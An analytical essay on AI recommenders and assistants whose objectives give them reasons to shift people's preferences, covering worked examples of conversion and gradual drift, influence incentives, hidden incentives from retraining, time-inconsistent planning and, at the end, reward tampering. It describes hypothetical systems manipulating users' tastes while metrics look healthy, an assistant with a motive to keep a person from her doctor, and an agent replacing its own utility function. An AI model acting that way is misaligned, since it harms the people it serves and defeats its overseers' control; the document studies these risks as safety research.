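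Parfit's preferred repair is to count only *global* preferences, which are about one's life as a whole or some part of it considered as a whole. The addict's global preference is not to be an addict. Parfit rejects the more obvious repair, leaving out desires that the person would rather not have, because someone in great pain would also rather not have the desire for the pain to stop, and that desire surely counts. *Life satisfaction and its discontents* (2025) argues that theories that identify well-being with satisfaction with one's life give the same verdicts as a global theory of this kind. If so, asking people about their lives as a whole may be one way to apply such a theory.

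Global preferences give the right answer for the addict, and they would also protect the person whose two selves both want the agent to hold back. But they don't help with Bob, because the original Bob wants a life without conspiracy theories and the believer wants a life full of them. Their global preferences conflict as much as their momentary ones.

### Could converting Bob be right if the numbers are right?

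As Carroll and colleagues discuss, a committed defender of the real-time total might respond that if a believer's evening of conspiracy videos really is worth 100, and the original Bob's quiet evening really is worth 10, then Bob is better off as a believer. Anyone who finds this hard to accept probably doubts the numbers. Diana's case, which has the same numbers, gives the defence some support, because many people would say that the trainer does her a favour.

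But for the defence to work, the numbers must be accurate, and we must also be able to add them up over time and compare them between selves.

Carroll and colleagues accept the first assumption for their purposes, since all the objectives they compare use sums, but they note that philosophers dispute it as an account of how well a life goes. Parfit objects that in a sum, enough quantity can always make up for lower quality. He compares fifty superb years with an endless life that is barely worth living. If we add up the good in each day, the endless life eventually has the higher total, but he does not believe that it would be better. Likewise, in the real-time total, enough evenings of approval make up for any loss at the start.

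Letting a desire's strength at one moment decide how much it counts also causes a problem. Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires*, discusses *simple concurrentism*, the view that fulfilling a desire benefits someone in proportion to its strength at the time. This is close to the real-time total. One attraction of the view is that it can explain why getting something is no benefit if you stopped wanting it just before. But it also implies that a driver with road rage can benefit more from shouting at another motorist than from finishing a book they have moderately wanted to finish for years. Mariqueo-Russell proposes that the average strength of a desire and the time someone has held it should both count. This would reduce the weight of a new believer's scores at first, but that weight would grow the longer the app kept him converted.

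The comparison between selves is harder to defend. Suppose we divide the believer's scores by ten, so that he gives 10 to a showing and −10 to a step without one. He still wants the same things. But converting Bob and keeping him converted for H steps now earns −100 + 10(H − 1), which is less than the 10H for doing nothing, for any H. Whether the app should convert Bob therefore depends on how strongly a believer feels compared with the original Bob, a comparison neither of them needs to make when scoring his own options.

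Feedback may not settle it either. When a person picks one of two options, only the difference between their scores matters, so a constant like the extra 20 doesn't affect the choice. A rating out of five could reveal it, but only if the person uses the scale the same way after their preferences have changed. Carroll and colleagues chose their numbers as plausible results of asking a person in each state for scores, which is very different from measuring how well each evening goes.

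*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) describes a common approach to changing preferences, which treats each time step as a separate generation and aggregates across generations. This approach also assumes that utilities are comparable. But each of its generations has preferences about what happens to all the others, whereas the real-time total uses only each self's view of its own step.

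Another option is to rescale the scores before combining them. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) treats one person's successive selves as parties in conflict and measures each self's utility against the best and worst alternatives available. We can apply this kind of rescaling to the examples by having each self score whole plans from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, then adding the scores. When both selves want the agent to hold back, holding back wins because each gives it a 1. In Bob's case, every plan ties because, over three steps, each showing lowers the original Bob's score by a third of a point and raises the believer's by the same amount. So the rescaling prevents the agent from overruling both selves, but it cannot choose between two selves who disagree. It also gives the believer equal weight even if he will exist only because the app creates him.

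A defender could avoid the measurement problem by assuming that the scores measure happiness on a scale that all the person's selves share. The extra 20 would then be a real gain, and the person who wants the agent to hold back would be wrong about their own good. This position is consistent, but it conflicts with Carroll and colleagues' view that the agent should respect the person's autonomy when all their selves agree. An agent that overrules all of them is also no longer serving their preferences in any ordinary sense.

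The defender might instead say that Bob's original scores were too mild. If becoming a believer is so bad, he should have given the first showing a score low enough to outweigh everything that follows. Over ten steps, doing nothing earns 100 and converting him earns 900 from the believer, so a score of −801 would be enough. Carroll and colleagues reply that this amounts to strategic voting, because Bob would be setting his score to counter the believer's and get the result he wants. If he can do that, the believer should be able to do it too. By giving 101 to each showing instead of 100, the believer brings the total for conversion to −801 + 909 = 108, and it wins again. The original Bob then needs −810, and the two can keep adjusting their scores in this way indefinitely.

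One could object that the original Bob isn't bidding, and that perhaps he sincerely thinks losing his present outlook would be a disaster, and a greater one the longer it lasted. But then his score for a single step has to include his view of all the later steps, which the real-time total was meant to leave to whoever is living through them. The defender could also stop the bidding by letting only the present Bob adjust his scores, on the grounds that the believer may never exist. That seems reasonable, but it lets the present Bob decide what happens to his successors, as present-preference planning does.

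## How small steps change a person without a long-range plan

Under the real-time total, the app converts Bob because the believer's later scores make up for the original Bob's first objection. Under single-step scoring, the app doesn't count those later scores. It compares −100 for a showing with 10 for doing nothing, so it does nothing, however many steps follow. But Bob stays as he is only because his conversion would begin with something he strongly dislikes. If each step towards a new taste is slightly pleasant, an agent that considers only the present step will take all of them, and can move the person far from where they started.

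### Twenty servings, each a little stronger

In the example with content of varying strength, a person with taste θ gives a serving of strength a the score a − (a − θ)². The derivative with respect to a is 1 − 2(a − θ), which is zero at a = θ + 0.5. An agent that maximizes this score one step at a time therefore always serves content half a unit stronger than the person is used to. That content scores θ + 0.25, a quarter of a point more than content that matches the person's taste. The taste then rises to the strength just served, so at the next step the agent serves content another half unit stronger.

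| Step | Strength served | Score by the taste at that step | Score by the starting taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.25 | −0.75 |
| 10 | 5 | 4.75 | −20 |
| 20 | 10 | 9.75 | −90 |

At the twentieth step the content has strength 10. By then the person scores it 9.75, but at the start they would have scored it −90 and all twenty servings −612.5 in total.

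This drift is harder to notice than the plan that maximizes the real-time total, which over ten steps starts with three servings the person dislikes. In the drift, every serving gets a positive score and the scores keep rising, so a developer who tracks satisfaction will see steady improvement. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) makes the same point about measures of engagement, which assign no value to a change in preferences. A system could completely overwrite someone's preferences and still seem to perform well as long as the person stayed engaged.

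Smaller steps only slow the drift. If a designer lets the assistant serve content at most 0.1 stronger than the person's taste, the content reaches strength 10 after a hundred servings instead of twenty. Like the ten-step plan, the drift depends on the first term of the score, which rewards stronger content.

The person's approval of each step doesn't show that they approved the whole change, so the assistant can't be defended on that ground. Someone with fixed, consistent preferences who prefers strength 0.5 to 0, 1 to 0.5, and so on up to 10 must also prefer 10 to 0. But in the example, the person approves the steps under twenty different sets of preferences. Under the original set, they prefer 0.5 to 0, have no preference between 1 and 0, and prefer 0 to 1.5.

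Each of the twenty selves can also compare the whole series with twenty servings of strength 0. For a self with taste θ, the series is better by 210θ − 612.5 points, which is positive only if θ is above about 2.9. The selves at the first six steps would therefore turn the series down, and the other fourteen would accept it. But earlier servings produced the tastes of those fourteen, so asking the person late in the process is a poor check on whether it should have started.

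### Influence as a means and as a side effect

An agent can change someone because the change will bring higher scores, or as a side effect of getting a high score now. Single-step scoring produces only the second kind of change. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) use a causal influence diagram to make this distinction precise. The diagram marks the agent's actions and rewards, and its arrows run from each variable to the ones it affects. Roughly, an agent has an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable if being able to set that variable independently would change how much reward it could get. For a single decision, such an incentive can exist only if a path of arrows leads from the action, through the variable, to the reward.

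The real-time total has such a path, because today's serving changes tomorrow's taste, which affects tomorrow's score. Under single-step scoring, today's serving still changes tomorrow's taste, but only today's reward counts, and tomorrow's taste can't affect it. The diagram therefore shows no incentive to control the person's taste, even though that taste rises by half a unit at every step.

Carroll and colleagues would say there is an influence incentive, because the only optimal policy serves θ + 0.5 and so changes how the taste develops. To show how broad their definition is, they describe an objective that rewards an agent only for acting as randomly as possible. The agent ignores how its actions affect people, but the objective still has an influence incentive if random actions happen to shift people's preferences.

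The definitions differ because they serve different purposes. Causal-incentive analysis is about what an agent does intentionally, in the sense of using one thing to get another. Suppose two recipes would score equally well tonight, but only one would shift the person's taste towards content that scores higher. That recipe has the higher real-time total, while single-step scoring rates the two equally. Or suppose a holiday would return the person's taste to 0. A single-step assistant would start again at 0.5, but one that maximizes the real-time total might have a reason to prevent the holiday. Removing the motive to influence the person's taste therefore improves safety.

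Whether removing an agent's incentive to influence people is enough depends on how harmful the side effects are. Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world *stable* if actions that aren't aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. It is like a puzzle box that comes apart under the right pressure in the right places, but survives being fumbled with or even used as a mallet. They suggest that people's political beliefs might be fairly stable, since most people can think critically and are pulled in many directions by different influences. But they say that nobody knows how to prove that a system is stable, and that an agent without the incentive may still affect people systematically.

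The taste in the content example isn't stable in this sense, because every serving pushes it the same way. Carroll and colleagues doubt that real domains are stable either, citing a simulated recommender in Farquhar and colleagues' own paper, so they count side effects too. Their definition is a better guide to what will happen to a person, but the causal definition is more useful for choosing a remedy. For example, cutting the path from preferences to reward would do nothing about the twenty servings, because single-step scoring has no such path.

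### How the horizon changes the incentive

Carroll and colleagues show that an agent that looks further than one step ahead sometimes does better, because it can take into account where its actions lead. In one of their examples, a recommender chooses between news and clickbait. Clickbait scores higher at first, but it leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, which lowers later scores. A recommender that plans one step ahead serves clickbait to any user who still trusts it, while one that plans two or more steps ahead serves news because its plan includes the loss of trust. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons.

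The result changes if the horizon is the length of the episode. The best policy then serves news at every step except the last, when it serves clickbait, because the user's disillusionment comes after scoring stops. A longer episode only delays the clickbait.

A longer horizon also has drawbacks. It makes more kinds of influence possible, since an agent trained with a five-step horizon can't learn to carry out a ten-step manipulation. It also gives influence more time to increase the agent's reward, as with Bob, whose conversion becomes worthwhile at three steps. A recommender that gives up clickbait because of its long-term downsides may therefore learn to make users addicted. This example from Carroll and colleagues is hypothetical, but it shows why a designer can't judge a horizon by one kind of influence alone.

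All of these effects appear in one example from the paper's appendix. An agent must choose at the start between leaving a person alone and influencing them, and it can't switch later. If it leaves the person alone, it earns 1 point per step. If it influences them, their preferences take two steps to change, and the agent loses 10 points at each of those steps. It then earns 9 points at the third step, 8 at the fourth, 7 at the fifth and so on, until the points per step fall below zero.

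| Horizon | Total for leaving the person alone | Total for influencing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −10 (no change in preferences yet) |
| 2 | 2 | −20 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 11 | 11 | 25 |
| 15 | 15 | 19 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 |

With a horizon of 1 step, the agent can't change the person's preferences. With 2 to 5 steps it can, but doing so isn't optimal. Influence is optimal for horizons from 6 to 15, and from 16 steps on its later drawbacks outweigh its benefits. A designer who tested horizons of 5 and 20 would find no problem at either and might wrongly assume that the horizons in between were safe. Carroll and colleagues also construct an artificial case in which influence is optimal for every odd horizon and suboptimal for every even one, so there is no length beyond which influence is always suboptimal or always optimal.

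In the content example, by contrast, no choice of horizon removes the influence. The sum never includes a penalty for the stronger content, because by the time the person sees it, their preferences have changed and they no longer object to it.

### When a short-sighted system acquires a long horizon

It can also be hard to tell what a system's horizon is. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) published early tests of this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive *hidden* if a behaviour would improve a learner's performance but the learner acts as if it would not. For example, a recommender that sees only the next click may have no way to discover that driving away its less predictable users would make its task easier. They warned that a seemingly harmless change to the training method could reveal such an incentive.

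In one test by Krueger and colleagues, a learner repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating at the present step, but it reduces the next step's reward by a full point. A learner trained only on its present reward should therefore defect every time, and the basic learners did. The researchers then added an outer training loop, which ran many learners in parallel and regularly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. Learners that happened to cooperate did better over time, so the outer loop copied them, and with large populations cooperation often became common. The outer loop favoured learners that behaved as if they planned ahead, even though nothing in their individual training rewarded planning.

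An outer loop wasn't necessary. Krueger and colleagues also tested Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, and set it to ignore future rewards. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. The learner usually repeated its last move, so it mostly cooperated after cooperating, which earns 0, or defected after defecting, which earns −0.5. Cooperating could therefore look about as good as defecting.

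In a simulated news recommender, the outer loop made predictions more accurate, but it also made users' interests shift faster and further. Krueger and colleagues designed the simulated users to change in response to recommendations, so the experiment is evidence about training methods but provides little evidence about real readers. As a remedy, they proposed moving learners between copies of the environment so that none benefits from its own earlier influence. This worked in the simple tests but not in the recommender.

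Carroll and colleagues describe a more ordinary way for this to happen. Suppose a recommender predicts, for each video it could show next, how long the user will go on watching in that session, and shows the video with the highest prediction. It compares single videos and never plans a sequence. But the data it learns from include the rest of each session, and so reflect what the recommender showed later and how the user responded. The developers then repeat the following steps:

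1. They deploy the recommender and record what happens in each session.
2. They train the predictor on these records, so that it learns how sessions tend to go after each choice, given the way the current recommender behaves.
3. They deploy a new recommender that makes the choices with the highest predictions.

In reinforcement learning, this procedure is called *policy iteration*. If the predictions are accurate enough, repeating it leads to the policy with the highest long-term metric, the one a long-range planner would choose. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the effective horizon of such a system may be the longest horizon in the metrics it optimizes. They found that some practitioners already knew this, but they knew of no published argument for it, so they provided one.

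The content example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the first version of the assistant serves content that matches the person's taste, with some random variation, in sessions of ten servings. If it opens with strength a for someone at taste 0, that serving scores a − a², and the nine that follow score about a each, because they match the new taste. The session total is therefore about 10a − a², apart from a constant loss from the random variation. An accurate predictor trained on these sessions will give its highest rating to a = 5. The retrained assistant still chooses one serving at a time, but it opens with strength 5 instead of about 0. This is also the first serving in the ten-step plan that maximizes the real-time total. In this example, one round of retraining reproduces the entire plan, although more complicated cases may take many rounds.

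In practice, these predictions are hard to make because a single recommendation has a tiny effect on what someone does over the following months. In *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023) compare estimating that effect to measuring how one unhealthy meal affects a person's lifetime health. They nevertheless built a system that does this for podcasts at Spotify, where it serves hundreds of millions of listeners. It scores each recommendation partly by how likely the listener is to form a lasting habit with the show, which they identify as one step of policy iteration. In one test, it increased the listening time attributable to recommendations by 81% over 60 days for the users it affected. This isn't evidence of harm, since a listener may be glad to have found a podcast to return to every week, but it does show that a system can pursue a goal two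 months away through individual recommendations. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) notes that developers still often optimize recommenders for short-term measures instead.

The same argument applies to chatbots. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, prove that a new policy does at least as well as the old one over whole conversations if it improves each reply, judged by how the conversation is expected to turn out when the old policy continues it. They trained a language model this way in six simulated negotiation games, over four rounds of deployment and retraining. In five of the six games, it got better results than a version trained on each reply separately. In some games, it also learned, without being given a strategy, to reveal less about its own priorities and to trade small concessions for larger gains. This shows that training on single replies can produce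 long-range strategies, but because the negotiating partner was a fixed language model, it does not show that those strategies would include changing the partner's preferences.

These results are about systems that optimize a long-term metric, but repeated retraining can also interact with drift when the metric is short-term. Research on *performative prediction* studies models that change the people they make predictions about. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of this work, describes a cycle in which developers optimize a model and its deployment then shifts the data. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, extend the framework to populations that also change for outside reasons, and work out when repeated retraining keeps up with the changes. But a model can keep up with people's changing tastes without serving them well. The single-step assistant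 keeps up perfectly, and it gets the person to strength 10 by responding to their current taste at every step.

### When the change is welcome

The twenty-serving calculation doesn't show that the change is bad. Suppose instead that a is the length of a run and θ is the length a beginner is used to. A trainer who chooses each run only by how the beginner would score it that day adds half a unit every time. After twenty sessions, the beginner is running a distance she would have scored at −90 at the start, and most people would call this good training.

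Diana's case, with the AI personal trainer, raises the same problem for a sudden change. Under single-step scoring, the trainer never gets her off the couch, because she objects to nudges while she is tired. It starts nudging her only if something else energizes her. If the trainer instead maximizes the real-time total over three or more steps, it nudges her from the start. Bob's numbers are identical, so under each of these objectives the app treats him as the trainer treats Diana. Single-step scoring prevents a change Diana might be grateful for, but allows any change, good or bad, that comes in pleasant steps.

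If it is right to leave Bob alone but nudge Diana, no objective based only on the numbers can get both cases right. One objection is that the model is incomplete and should include whatever makes the cases different. Carroll and colleagues accept that a model could do this in principle, but doubt that designers could elicit every morally relevant fact from people and express it in scores. Someone who gives more weight to Diana's present wishes could also reject the intuition that the trainer should nudge her.

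The runner example suggests that ordinary ratings leave out the reason behind a score. A beginner who rates a long run −90 may mean that she couldn't bear it today, or that she doesn't want to become someone who runs that far. In the first case, her fitness belongs in the state of the outside world, and her preferences needn't have changed. In the second, the trainer is turning her into someone she doesn't want to become. Someone could ask her which she means before the first session, but single-step scoring doesn't involve asking, because each score covers only one run.

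But this question would not distinguish Diana from Bob. In the model, the tired Diana objects to nudges even for times when she would be energized, just as the original Bob objects to conspiracy videos even for times when he would be a believer. Anyone who still thinks the trainer should nudge her needs a different reason, such as that she chose to have a trainer, or that she thinks more clearly when energized. Krueger and colleagues add that an agent with no incentive to change people's preferences is often better than one with an incentive to preserve them, since good arguments and new evidence should be free to change people's minds. But an agent can make an exception for such changes only if its designers tell it how they came about, and none of the scores include that information.

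## When a plan made under present preferences is later abandoned

Under present-preference planning, an agent can abandon an earlier plan because it plans again at every step. If Alice's assistant plans a month of vegetables on Monday and she wants fast food on Friday, the assistant drops more than three weeks of the old plan. Single-step scoring avoids this problem because it considers only the present step, so the agent has no plan to drop. Economists have studied the problem since the 1950s in people who plan for themselves, such as savers who keep putting off saving. Much of what they found also applies to an agent that plans for someone else.

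### What counts as inconsistency

A plan here is a policy, so it covers every situation that might come up. Someone who plans to walk if it is dry and drive if it is wet does not abandon the plan by driving in the rain. An agent is *time-inconsistent* if it reaches a situation its plan covered and does something other than what it planned. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) concluded that people who are free to reconsider a plan generally won't keep to it, even when their desires and means turn out as they expected.

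Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, give an exact condition for agents whose rewards stay the same but whose weights on different dates may change. Let d_t^k be the weight that the agent gives, when it plans at step k, to a reward at step t. The agent is time-consistent in every environment exactly when, for each k, there is a number α_k such that

d_t^k = α_k d_t^1 for all t ≥ k.

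Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change any choice, so an agent that meets this condition has no reason to revise its plan. If the condition fails, the relative weight of some pair of dates changes over time, and in some environment the agent reverses a choice between them.

One cause of such reversals is how people discount the future. As Lattimore and Hutter note, many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later they prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow. Suppose a person divides each amount by one plus the delay in days, a simple form of *hyperbolic* discounting. At first the larger sum is worth 110/32 ≈ 3.44 and the smaller one 100/31 ≈ 3.23. Thirty days later the larger sum is worth 110/2 = 55 and the smaller one 100. Under *exponential* discounting, each extra day multiplies the value by the same factor, so the person prefers the same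 sum on every date. Strotz proved that if the discount depends only on the delay, only exponential discounting avoids reversals.

A planning window that moves forward has a similar effect. An agent that counts the next ten steps equally and ignores the rest gives the eleventh step no weight now and full weight one step later. If the agent instead counts every step up to a fixed final date, its weights never change.

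Preferences can also change while the weights on dates stay the same. On Monday, Alice's assistant scores Friday's dinner by what she wants on Monday, and on Friday it scores the same dinner by what she wants on Friday. Such a change can be hard for an observer to distinguish from unusual discounting. According to Carroll and colleagues, many economists after Strotz explained apparent changes of preference as unusual discounting by people with fixed underlying preferences. That explanation works well for someone who always wants to start a diet tomorrow, but not for Bob, because his two selves disagree about conspiracy videos on every date.

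### Why the real-time total keeps to its plan

Suppose an agent maximizes the real-time total up to a fixed final step, and its state includes the person's current preferences. Let V_t(s, θ) be the highest expected total it can still earn from step t on. Then V_H = 0, and for earlier steps

V_t(s, θ) = max_a E[ R_θ(s, a) + V_{t+1}(s′, θ′) ].

This is a *Bellman equation*, which lets us solve a long problem by working backwards from its end. It also shows why the agent keeps to its plan. If the agent followed the best plan to step t and then found a better way to continue, the original plan could not have been the best one, because the steps already taken contribute a fixed amount and the whole plan would have scored higher with the better continuation. The agent may switch between equally good continuations, but it never gains by departing from its plan.

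The argument needs each future step to have the same score no matter when the agent plans. The real-time total meets this requirement because Friday's score always comes from Friday's preferences. In present-preference planning, the agent at step k instead solves

W_t(s, θ; θ_k) = max_a E[ R_{θ_k}(s, a) + W_{t+1}(s′, θ′; θ_k) ].

At the next step, the agent solves the equation again with θ_{k+1} in place of θ_k, and the continuation that was best under θ_k may not be best under θ_{k+1}. Fixing the final date doesn't prevent this. Neither does adding θ to the state, because the agent can know exactly what Alice will want on Friday and still score Friday by what she wants today.

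Strotz had already identified a general condition for consistent planning. The utility of a day's consumption can depend in any way on the date of that day, but not on the date from which the person evaluates it. R_{θ_t} satisfies this condition, but R_{θ_k} does not. Pettigrew's weighted average of a person's selves can also fail it. Carroll and colleagues point out that reassessing the weights at every decision could produce inconsistent plans, even if the choices of weights are reasonable.

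An agent can keep to its plans without serving the person well. The app that converts Bob to raise the real-time total never abandons its plan, and neither would an assistant that scored everything by Alice's first request.

### Always planning to leave

An agent can be inconsistent even when nobody's preferences change. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an agent keeps planning to leave and never does. Suppose staying earns 1 point per step, while leaving earns 3 points once and nothing afterwards. If the agent plans ten steps ahead, staying throughout earns 10 points, leaving at once earns 3, and staying for nine steps before leaving earns 9 + 3 = 12. The agent therefore plans to leave on the tenth step, but it repeats this calculation at every step and gets the same result, so it always stays. The same happens with any plan of two or more steps, while an agent that plans only one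 step ahead leaves immediately.

If the task ended after ten steps, the agent would score 2 points less by never going. But if the task has no end, the agent is right to stay, because it earns an average of 1 point per step, while an agent that goes at some point has a long-run average of 0. The agent is always wrong about what it will do, but this doesn't lower its average score.

In a similar example from Lattimore and Hutter, the same habit leaves the agent with nothing. The agent can collect a single reward, worth 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. If it plans two steps ahead, it prefers 2/3 at the next step to 1/2 now, then 3/4 to 2/3, and so it waits forever. An agent with exponential discounting eventually takes the reward, because the next increase is too small to be worth the delay. Discounting can have the same effect on a person. The smoker in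 *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (2015) always intends to quit later and never does.

Lattimore and Hutter observe that moving windows are nonetheless common, for example in game-playing programs that search to a fixed depth, and that serious trouble seems rare because few games reward waiting in this way. They also prove that, judged by the agent's first set of weights, the loss from changing plans is at most roughly the sum of the differences between each set of weights and the next. Rounding errors therefore do little harm, but many small changes can add up, and in one of their constructions the loss comes close to this limit.

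### Naive, committed and sophisticated planners

Strotz distinguished three ways of dealing with one's own inconsistency. A *naive* planner doesn't notice it. At every step, this planner chooses the plan that looks best and expects to follow it, but carries out only the part that comes before the next time they reconsider. A *committed* planner binds later selves to the original plan. A *sophisticated* planner can't bind later selves but can predict what they will do, and so chooses the best plan that they will carry out.

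Peter Hammond's 1976 example of a potential addict shows how these planners differ. The person would most like to try a drug for a while and then stop, and would rather never start than become addicted. But once they start, they will want to continue. The naive planner starts, expecting to stop, and becomes addicted, while the sophisticated planner never starts. Only a planner who can make sure they will stop gets their first choice.

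Strotz saw commitment as common. He had his own salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, giving up interest he could have used, and he described joining the army as perhaps the supreme commitment device open to most people. He thought that people would commit themselves even more often if they were sure of their future tastes and opportunities. Because they are unsure, they will also give something up to keep their options open. Commitment may be easier for an AI assistant than for people, since Carroll and colleagues remark that an assistant can credibly commit to a plan if the person can't switch it off.

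Economists took longer to work out what a sophisticated planner should do. Strotz proposed that such a person should replace their true discount function with an exponential one that falls at the same rate at the present moment. Robert Pollak showed in 1968 that this was wrong, as Shefrin (2025) recounts in *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models*. The right amount to spend today depends on what every later self will do with the rest of the money, which can't be worked out from the discount rate at one moment. Economists now usually treat the problem as a game with one player for each date. They work out what the last player will do, then the best choice for the player before, and so on back to the present.

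In 1973, Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari showed that when tastes change, a plan of this kind may not exist. Lattimore and Hutter prove that at least one always exists in their setting, which has finitely many actions, but there may be several. The agent that waits forever has exactly two. In one, it is ready to collect its reward at every odd step and earns 1/2. In the other, it is ready at every even step and earns 2/3.

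A sophisticated plan can also be a poor one. According to Shefrin, when a person discounts hyperbolically, all of their selves would prefer certain other plans to the sophisticated one. But the person can't follow any of those plans, because no self can rely on the next to do its part. Depending on the utility function, a sophisticated spender may at first spend more or less than a committed one.

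### Two servings, three planners

The example with content of varying strength shows what each kind of planner does when the agent's own actions change the person's preferences. The person starts with a taste of 0, scores content of strength a at a − (a − θ)², and then has a taste equal to the strength just served. Suppose the assistant serves twice, and we judge both servings, a₁ and a₂, by the starting taste. Their value is

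a₁ − a₁² + a₂ − a₂².

A committed assistant maximizes each part separately. It serves 0.5 and 0.5, for a value of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

A naive assistant makes the same plan and serves 0.5 first. The person's taste is then 0.5, and under that taste the best second serving is 1, so the assistant drops the plan and serves 1. By the starting taste, content of strength 1 is worth 1 − 1 = 0, so the two servings together are worth only 0.25.

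A sophisticated assistant knows that the second serving will be half a unit stronger than the first. It therefore puts a₂ = a₁ + 0.5 into the formula, which becomes

0.25 + a₁ − 2a₁².

This is highest at a₁ = 0.25. The assistant serves 0.25 and then 0.75, for a value of 0.375. It makes the first serving weaker than the person would like because a stronger one would change the taste that determines the second.

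The following table adds the plan that maximizes the real-time total.

| Assistant | Servings | Value by the starting taste | Value by the taste at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Sophisticated | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.6875 |
| Naive | 0.5, 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Maximizes the real-time total | 1, 1.5 | −0.75 | 1.25 |

The naive assistant does worse than the committed and sophisticated ones by the person's starting taste, but better than both by the tastes the person has at the time, because its second serving suits their changed taste. We can calculate that the assistant abandoned its plan and how much worse the result is by the starting taste. We can conclude that the person is worse off only if we have already decided that the starting taste is the right standard.

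The differences become much larger over twenty servings. A committed assistant serves 0.5 every time, which is worth 5 by the starting taste. A naive assistant begins with the same plan, but after each serving it makes a new plan to raise the amount by another half unit and keep it there, so the amount rises with every serving. Its twenty servings are the same as under single-step scoring and are worth −612.5 by the starting taste. Looking further ahead makes no difference here because the assistant scores the whole future by today's taste, and under that score today's serving doesn't affect the value of later ones.

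We can find the sophisticated plan by working backwards. The last serving raises the taste by 1/2, and the one before it by 1/4. With three servings left, a rise of x puts them at x, x + 1/4 and x + 3/4 above the current taste, and the best x is 1/6. In general, the rise with m servings left is 1/(2m). Over twenty servings, the assistant starts at a strength of 0.025 and ends at about 1.8, for a value of about 0.9 by the starting taste. It avoids most of the drift but gives up more than four fifths of what a committed assistant would achieve. Nearly two thirds of that loss comes from the last three servings, which are much too strong for the starting taste, and most of the rest comes from the weak early servings.

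### When dropping the plan is a fault

Abandoning a plan often wastes work. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that may push rocks into a goal area and later clear them out to make room for diamonds. Alice's assistant might fill her freezer with vegetables on Monday and throw them away on Friday. If it could not have known that she would change her mind, its decision was reasonable but turned out badly. The waste is harder to excuse if she changes her mind every Friday and the assistant still fills the freezer every Monday.

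Others can also exploit an inconsistent planner. Suppose the person who divides each sum by one plus the delay has been promised $100 in 30 days. A dealer offers to exchange this for $110 in 31 days, for a fee of 20 cents. The person accepts, since the exchange is worth about 21 cents to them. Thirty days later, the dealer offers to reverse the exchange for $40. They accept because $100 today is now worth $45 more to them than $110 tomorrow. They end up with the original $100, less $40.20 in fees. A sophisticated person who foresaw the second offer would refuse the first.

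Someone who has truly changed their mind may make similar trades. They might pay to join a gym and later pay to cancel, and most people would not call this irrational, because the second fee gets them what they now want. The dealer's customer looks foolish because they could have avoided both fees by doing nothing, and they knew from the start everything that would happen. One reasonable test for Alice's assistant is therefore whether another course of action would have been better for all the selves involved. If she wants vegetables every Monday and fast food every Friday, paying to start and cancel a vegetable delivery each week fails the test, because buying vegetables on Mondays without a subscription would suit both Alices better.

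Many cases that pass this test are still difficult, because Monday's Alice and Friday's Alice want incompatible things. Strotz denied that people should keep to an old plan merely because it once looked best. But he found it hard to say whose wishes should count, since "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals". He tentatively suggested trusting people's judgement about how to divide things between future dates, provided none of those dates is close. He worried most about decisions that bring immediate satisfaction but make people worse off later.

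Strotz's suggestion distinguishes two cases. On Friday, Alice might want fast food tonight but still want to eat well next month. In that case, she was better placed on Monday to decide about Friday, because she had nothing immediate at stake. Or she might no longer care about eating well next month either, and then none of her present preferences supports the old plan. Present-preference planning orders fast food tonight in both cases. In the first case it also plans vegetables for next month, but if each evening goes the same way, Alice never eats them.

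The suggestion doesn't help with Bob, because after his conversion he wants conspiracy videos next year as much as tonight. His new preferences are as settled as his old ones, and the objection to them is that the app produced them. Similarly, in the content example, the person's taste would have stayed at 0 if the assistant had left it alone. Each time the assistant revises its plan, it is responding to a change it caused, so the revision only weakly respects what the person wants now. If Alice had changed her mind after talking to her doctor, she should expect a good assistant to make the same revision.

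An agent can't tell these cases apart by foresight alone. The sophisticated assistant serves weak content because, if the person's tastes changed, it would go on to act against their present wishes. The same reasoning would apply if Alice's doctor were about to persuade her that her diet was too strict. An assistant that planned by her present wishes and foresaw that it would follow her new ones after the appointment could have a reason to keep her from going.

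## Current-reward-function optimization, applied to a person

An assistant with a reason to keep Alice from her doctor is much like a machine with a reason to keep programmers away from its reward function. Researchers study the machine's case as part of *reward tampering*, an agent's inappropriate influence on the process that produces its reward. One proposed remedy is current-reward-function optimization, in which the agent rates all future outcomes by its current reward function. Present-preference planning does the same with a person's preferences, so results about these machines may help predict what Alice's assistant will do. But the results depend on assumptions that are reasonable for software and much less so for Alice.

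### Scoring the future by today's reward function

A reward function is usually a computer program, and a capable agent might find a way to change it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, imagine an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. Because of a bug, it can also type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible value. If it does, it then only has to make sure nobody changes the function back.

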